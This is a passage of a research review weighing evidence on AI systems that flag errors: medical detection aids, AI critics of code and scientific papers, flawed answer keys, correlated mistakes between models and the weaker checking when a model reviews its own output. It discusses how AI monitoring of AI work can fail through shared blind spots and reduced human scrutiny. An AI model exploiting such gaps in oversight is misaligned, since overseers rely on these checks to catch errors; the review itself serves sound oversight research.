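These figures are especially useful because the second examination covers the whole bowel, including areas where the AI flagged nothing in the first. If doctors searched less carefully because they relied on the AI, the second examination can find the adenomas they overlooked, which then count toward the miss rate with AI. The fall in the miss rate therefore already accounts for any loss of vigilance.

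The miss rates are still underestimates, for the same reason that capture–recapture underestimated the bleeds in Stockholm. Suppose a group of patients has 100 adenomas. The first examination finds 60, and the second finds 20 of the remaining 40. The researchers will know of 80 adenomas and calculate a miss rate of 25%, although the first examination missed 40%. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* also warns that doctors may behave differently the second time. If a trial uses AI in the second examination only for patients who didn't have it in the first, the better second search will reveal more misses in that group and exaggerate the benefit of AI.

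*Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large review, assesses each product separately. For the five products with results from tandem trials, miss rates with AI were 0.43 to 0.66 times those without it, though for one of the five the difference could have been due to chance. The products added no more than a minute or two to each examination. But the doctors in every trial of detection aids knew whether they were using AI, and may have searched harder because researchers were watching.

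Downes and colleagues found no data on whether the AI prevents later bowel cancers or deaths. There is good reason to hope it does, since earlier research has linked finding more adenomas to a lower risk of later cancer. But many of the extra adenomas are small. In one trial Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma of 5 mm or less from 26.5% to 33.7%. Some of these small adenomas would never have become dangerous, though removing a harmless polyp is usually much easier on a patient than treating a harmless breast cancer.

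### What evidence would justify relying on an AI?

The evidence a hospital needs depends on what happens to scans the AI doesn't flag. If radiologists finish their own reading before they see the flags, and can then add findings but not remove them, a missing flag can do little harm, and the first two items below would be nearly enough. If fewer people, or nobody, will look at a scan without a flag, the hospital should want all six.

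1. The AI's catch rate on problems that people miss, with the misses established without the AI's help.
2. The number of false flags and the time people spend on them, from the same setting as the catches.
3. How well people detect problems that the AI doesn't flag, compared with how well they detect the same kind of problem without AI. Tandem and randomised trials include this effect in their totals. Measuring it separately takes a reader study or planted errors.
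4. Results by kind of problem, patient group, equipment and the experience of the people using the AI. MASAI tested one AI product with one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and its data didn't include race or ethnicity, as an expert points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).
5. Outcomes for patients, such as later cancers, harm from treatment, and deaths. Where these are too rare to measure, as in the AI Consult trial in Nairobi, there should at least be good evidence that the substitute measure predicts them.
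6. A new test after each update, on people's misses as well as on ordinary cases.

The last item is justified even for an update that makes an AI more accurate. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of the AI used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. All of the improvement was on cancers that radiologists had already found, so a hospital that tested the update only on those would overestimate how much it would help.

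### What regulators require

The FDA's requirements cover parts of this list. Its 2020 rule for radiology detection software requires manufacturers to show that doctors perform better with the product than without it, and to include enough cases from important groups of patients and types of equipment. That deals with much of the fourth item. Comparing doctors with and without the product also measures the combined effect of flags and the absence of flags, though usually in a reader study, where people may be more alert than they are at work.

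The rule doesn't require manufacturers to report separately how often the software catches what doctors miss, but they often have the data to calculate this rate. In a sequential study, doctors read first without the software's marks, so the results already show what each doctor missed and whether the software marked it. Publishing the rate would take very little extra work.

Requirements for triage software are further from what patients need. Manufacturers can demonstrate that it works by showing that doctors look at urgent images sooner. In LungIMPACT, qXR saved 13 hours on the report but made no clear difference to the diagnosis, and a product with those results could pass that test. The FDA doesn't generally require evidence that either kind of software improves patients' health.

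In December 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on plans that let a manufacturer get approval in advance for specified updates. The plan has to describe how the manufacturer will test each update. This is a sensible way to avoid a full review of every new version, but the tests don't have to include problems that people missed, and they don't show how the new version performs at a particular hospital.

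Monitoring after release is weaker still. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, but someone has to notice the connection first, which is hard when the AI contributed only by failing to flag a problem. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use.

Bodies that advise health services can ask for more evidence than regulators do. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) reviewed AI for chest X-rays and found too little evidence to recommend any product, although hospitals could already buy them. It named LungIMPACT as the only ongoing study that might answer the important clinical questions.

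LungIMPACT also shows that hospitals could do much of the monitoring themselves. Five trusts used records they already kept to match the AI's output on more than 93,000 X-rays with later cancer diagnoses. They found the 33 patients with lung cancer whose X-rays both the AI and the person reporting had classed as normal. Some of those cancers were probably invisible at the time, but a hospital that repeated the matching every year could re-examine the X-ray in each such case to check whether the cancer was visible.

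## Does the evidence carry over to AI that checks code, research and other written work?

A hospital can eventually find out which of its unflagged X-rays belonged to patients with cancer, but a software company or scientific journal can't get a complete list of the errors in a program or paper, because some surface years later and others never do. The denominator of the conditional catch rate is therefore unknown.

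Flags are also harder to judge. A radiologist can look at the spot marked on a scan, but a flag on a program or paper is an argument, for example that a function fails when a list is empty, and someone has to work out whether it is right. An AI may also have written the work, and it may tend to make the same mistakes as the AI that checks it.

### Early experiments with AI critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People found about 50% more flaws when they could read the critiques. Some flaws were natural mistakes, and others were in summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead.

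McAleese and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, studied computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid people to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and used the results to train a critic called CriticGPT. It is easy to check whether a critique has found a planted bug, but planted bugs may not resemble the ones a model makes by itself. For naturally occurring bugs in model-written code, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

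CriticGPT also described bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer invented bugs than it did alone and found about as many real ones. But the help was limited, since Jain and colleagues point out that people and CriticGPT together did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### What AI finds in papers that reviewers missed

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some came from the papers' human reviewers, and the rest came from three AI agents that were each limited to five per paper.

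About 26% of the AI criticisms raised a point that none of the paper's human reviewers had mentioned. The scientists judged 82% of these new criticisms correct, but only 48% correct, important and well supported. An AI review contained about four criticisms, so one AI would add roughly one correct new point per paper, and one that was also important and well supported for every two papers.

The AI agents and the human reviewers probably all missed many other problems, since one human reviewer typically raised only about 26% of the points another raised.

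The AI agents were wrong more often than the best human reviewers. The scientists rated 82% to 86% of the agents' criticisms correct, compared with 92% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer and 79% for the lowest-rated. Most of the agents' errors came from limited knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of long papers, or exaggerating minor issues. The agents used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

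Even the label "correct" is somewhat uncertain. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, because they rated most criticisms correct.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest field test, at the major AI conference AAAI-26, where each of 22,977 papers received one AI review alongside at least two human ones. Among committee members who answered a survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

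The people who answered chose to do so and may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews led to better decisions.

Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on 783 planted errors. It detected 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single simple prompt. It found 76% of the errors in technical correctness but only 45% of those in how a paper presented its significance. A language model had created the errors, so the test may contain few errors of the kinds that language models miss.

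Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so the other systems found 22 of the 29 errors that the best one missed. The seven errors that every system missed were all made by deleting information from a paper, which a reviewer can notice only by knowing what should have been there.

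Litvak did not count false positives. Combining the reviews might therefore give an author 22 more real errors to fix, but also a much longer list of complaints to check.

### AI code review in everyday work

Companies that make AI code reviewers report good results from using them on their own code. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its tool. In one case, the tool flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a live service's authentication. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it.

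Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true error rate could be higher, because an engineer can ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that developers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The researchers tuned the reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, even though it then misses somewhat more bugs, because developers bypass tools that waste their time.

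Their formula resembles the earlier one for setting a flag threshold, but it also includes the time people spend checking comments that turn out to be correct. A comment is worth making only if its chance of being correct exceeds (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*), where *S* is the time a correct comment saves, *V* is the time it takes to check any comment, and *F* is the additional time a false alarm wastes. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour and a false alarm wastes five minutes on top of the checking. If checking takes ten minutes, the chance has to exceed 23%. If checking takes one minute, as it might for a mark on a scan, the chance has to exceed only about 9%. A well-tuned reviewer therefore has to leave out more possible problems when its comments are harder to check.

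The formula assumes that people check the rest of the code as carefully as before. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may check less carefully if they start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

Outside these companies, developers seem to act on AI comments less often. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Developers also decline suggestions that are correct but trivial, so some of the other 83.4% may have been correct.

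An adopted suggestion also doesn't prove that there was a bug. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a developer can apply an edit or close a discussion without repairing any defect. It cites a deployment at the manufacturer Beko in which developers resolved 73.8% of the automated comments. That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 52.7% or the 16.6% above, because each measures a different event.

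None of these rates measures how much human reviewers missed. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes an attempt to measure this. Of 1,290 comments that ChatGPT made on code changes, 1,189 matched nothing that human reviewers had written. Two of the researchers began sorting these into real problems that people had missed and irrelevant remarks, but they disagreed on 9 of the first 30, so it is uncertain how many real problems ChatGPT caught that people had missed.

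AI also misses much of what people find. In *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), the AI missed about half of the problems that human reviewers had raised. It added more on lightly reviewed code changes, those with three or fewer human comments, where 82% of its findings were new, probably because the reviewers had left more to find.

Developers have noticed some of these gaps. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), about half said AI comments had missed some important issues. About half had worried, after relying on an AI review, that they hadn't reviewed the change closely enough themselves.

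Some evidence suggests that people are checking code less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked code changes in open-source AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes written without AI, and this rate stayed steady. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, and it fell below 30% for developers running fleets of AI agents. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of changes. They may have been paying less attention, but AI tools may also have fixed some problems before a person saw the code.

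### When the answer key is wrong

An AI checker is hard to score when the experts who supply the reference answers make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that experts had already solved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. The researchers initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they looked more closely, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers all proved right.

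Astra was solving problems, not reviewing solutions, but each of these disagreements revealed an error that an expert had overlooked. The researchers appear to have rechecked the experts' solutions only where Astra's differed, so they would have missed any error that Astra and an expert both made. Some of the experts had used AI to help solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

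*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found far more errors in an existing test. Graders had marked a model's answers wrong on 98 of the test's 230 physics questions. An audit found that the model was at fault in only 8 of these cases. The test was at fault in 86, and a grader in the other 4. After the researchers removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79%.

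Tests of code review have the same problem. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) asked six AI reviewers whether programs were correct. When the reviewers also had to give an explanation and a fix, they rejected 16.0% of the programs that the answer key labelled correct, up from 10.6%. But many of the rejected programs did contain defects. Among programs that were really correct, the rejection rate rose from 3.7% to 5.9%, so asking for an explanation and a fix still caused more false alarms, though far fewer than the answer key implied.

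Researchers can also undercount what an AI notices if they look only at its verdict. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model accepted 28 faulty patches at one setting, but its reviews described the defect in 16 of them. A developer could have learned of more than half of these bugs by reading the full reviews, but none from the verdicts alone.

### Helping people judge an AI's argument

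If a flag is an argument, its usefulness depends partly on how the AI presents it. Jain and colleagues tested this by asking online raters to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. They used sentences the AI was unsure about and showed different groups of raters different parts of its output.

Showing raters only search results and quoted evidence worked best. It raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when the verdict was wrong, and these losses roughly cancelled out the gains.

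The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as raters gained experience. Their unaided accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and after that the evidence made no clear difference. Showing experienced raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were without help. A company that tested its display only on new employees could choose one that makes them less accurate once they have experience.

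Better help for raters also can't fix errors on sentences they never see. When the researchers had the AI rate the sentences it was confident about and people rate the rest, showing the raters evidence increased the combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%, which leaves about 167 errors. The published accuracy rates imply that about 125 of these were on sentences the AI rated alone.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

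A second AI might catch some of those confident errors, but only if it doesn't make them too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or were more accurate, and the more accurate models did so even across companies.

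Suppose one model gets 200 questions wrong, and a second model that checks its answers would get 100 of those wrong too. If the two models give the same wrong answer to 60 of those 100, the checker will approve 60 errors. If its wrong answers were random, it would approve only 33. Either way, it would flag most of the errors, but the ones it approved would look safer because two models had agreed on them.

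The 60% may overstate how much the models' weaknesses have in common. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and the study didn't test whether people would choose them as often as the models did. The answer key may also contain errors, and where it does, two models that both give the correct answer will count as making the same mistake. This would happen most often with accurate models, so it could partly explain why they seem to share more errors.

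*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI, built to make grading decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Similar training could explain this, but so could unclear grading rules or disagreement among the human graders who supplied the reference scores.

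Shared errors reduce the value of a second AI reviewer, but they don't remove it. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, one AI raised about 27% of the points that a human reviewer had made. Three AIs together raised 46%, but would have raised about 61% if they had missed points independently. In Litvak's test, by contrast, adding more systems helped a great deal.

### When the checker resembles the author

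Most of the evidence on flagging comes from AI that checks human work. People miss things because they are tired or distracted, and software is neither. But if the same AI writes and reviews a program, whatever caused a mistake may also prevent the AI from noticing it. In the model of shared evidence described earlier, this would mean very high overlap.

Some tentative evidence of this comes from OpenAI, where the same underlying model writes and reviews code. Authors changed their code after 53% of its comments on human-written changes, but after only 46% of its comments on changes it had written itself. It also found a smaller share of the known bugs in its own code. But bugs in AI-written code might be harder for any reviewer to find. The test also included only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, so it left out any that both AI reviewers would miss.

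Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a different model reviews work better than the model that wrote it. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 programs and documents, in which 150 errors were planted. Two separate reviews by Opus caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. Planted errors are also a poor test of shared blind spots, because Opus didn't make those mistakes itself.

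Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, used natural errors. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each wrote programs for 116 tasks, and each then reviewed and rewrote both sets without running any code. Hidden tests decided which programs worked. The published results are enough to calculate how many faulty drafts each reviewer fixed and how many working drafts it broke:

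| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

Claude fixed more of Codex's errors than Codex did, which could be because it was a different model or because it was a better programmer. To separate these explanations, we can add the two models' success rates on each other's errors and subtract their success rates on their own errors. Each model's general skill and the difficulty of its errors count once in each sum, so they roughly cancel out. Any remaining difference is a penalty for checking one's own work.

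Here the calculation gives (79% + 30%) − (64% + 30%), or 15 percentage points. Shared blind spots would produce a gap in this direction, but Claude's drafts contained only ten errors, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take more than 300 errors from each writer.

A larger version of this experiment should include programs that people wrote for the same tasks. If each AI did badly only on its own errors, a team could solve the problem by having a different model review the code. If both AIs caught fewer of each other's errors than of human errors, switching models would help less, and results from checking human work would overstate how well AIs check AI-written work in general. Human reviewers should also check all the programs, to show whether people also find the errors in AI-written code harder to catch.

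Researchers could also rewrite each faulty program in another writer's style without changing the error. If a model then caught more of its own errors, the familiar style must have been part of the reason it missed them before.

AI that checks papers is harder to evaluate than AI that checks code, because papers have no equivalent of hidden tests. One option is to test it on papers whose errors were later exposed in published corrections, much as screening researchers use interval cancers. The AI's training data would have to predate the correction, or the AI might already have learned about the error.
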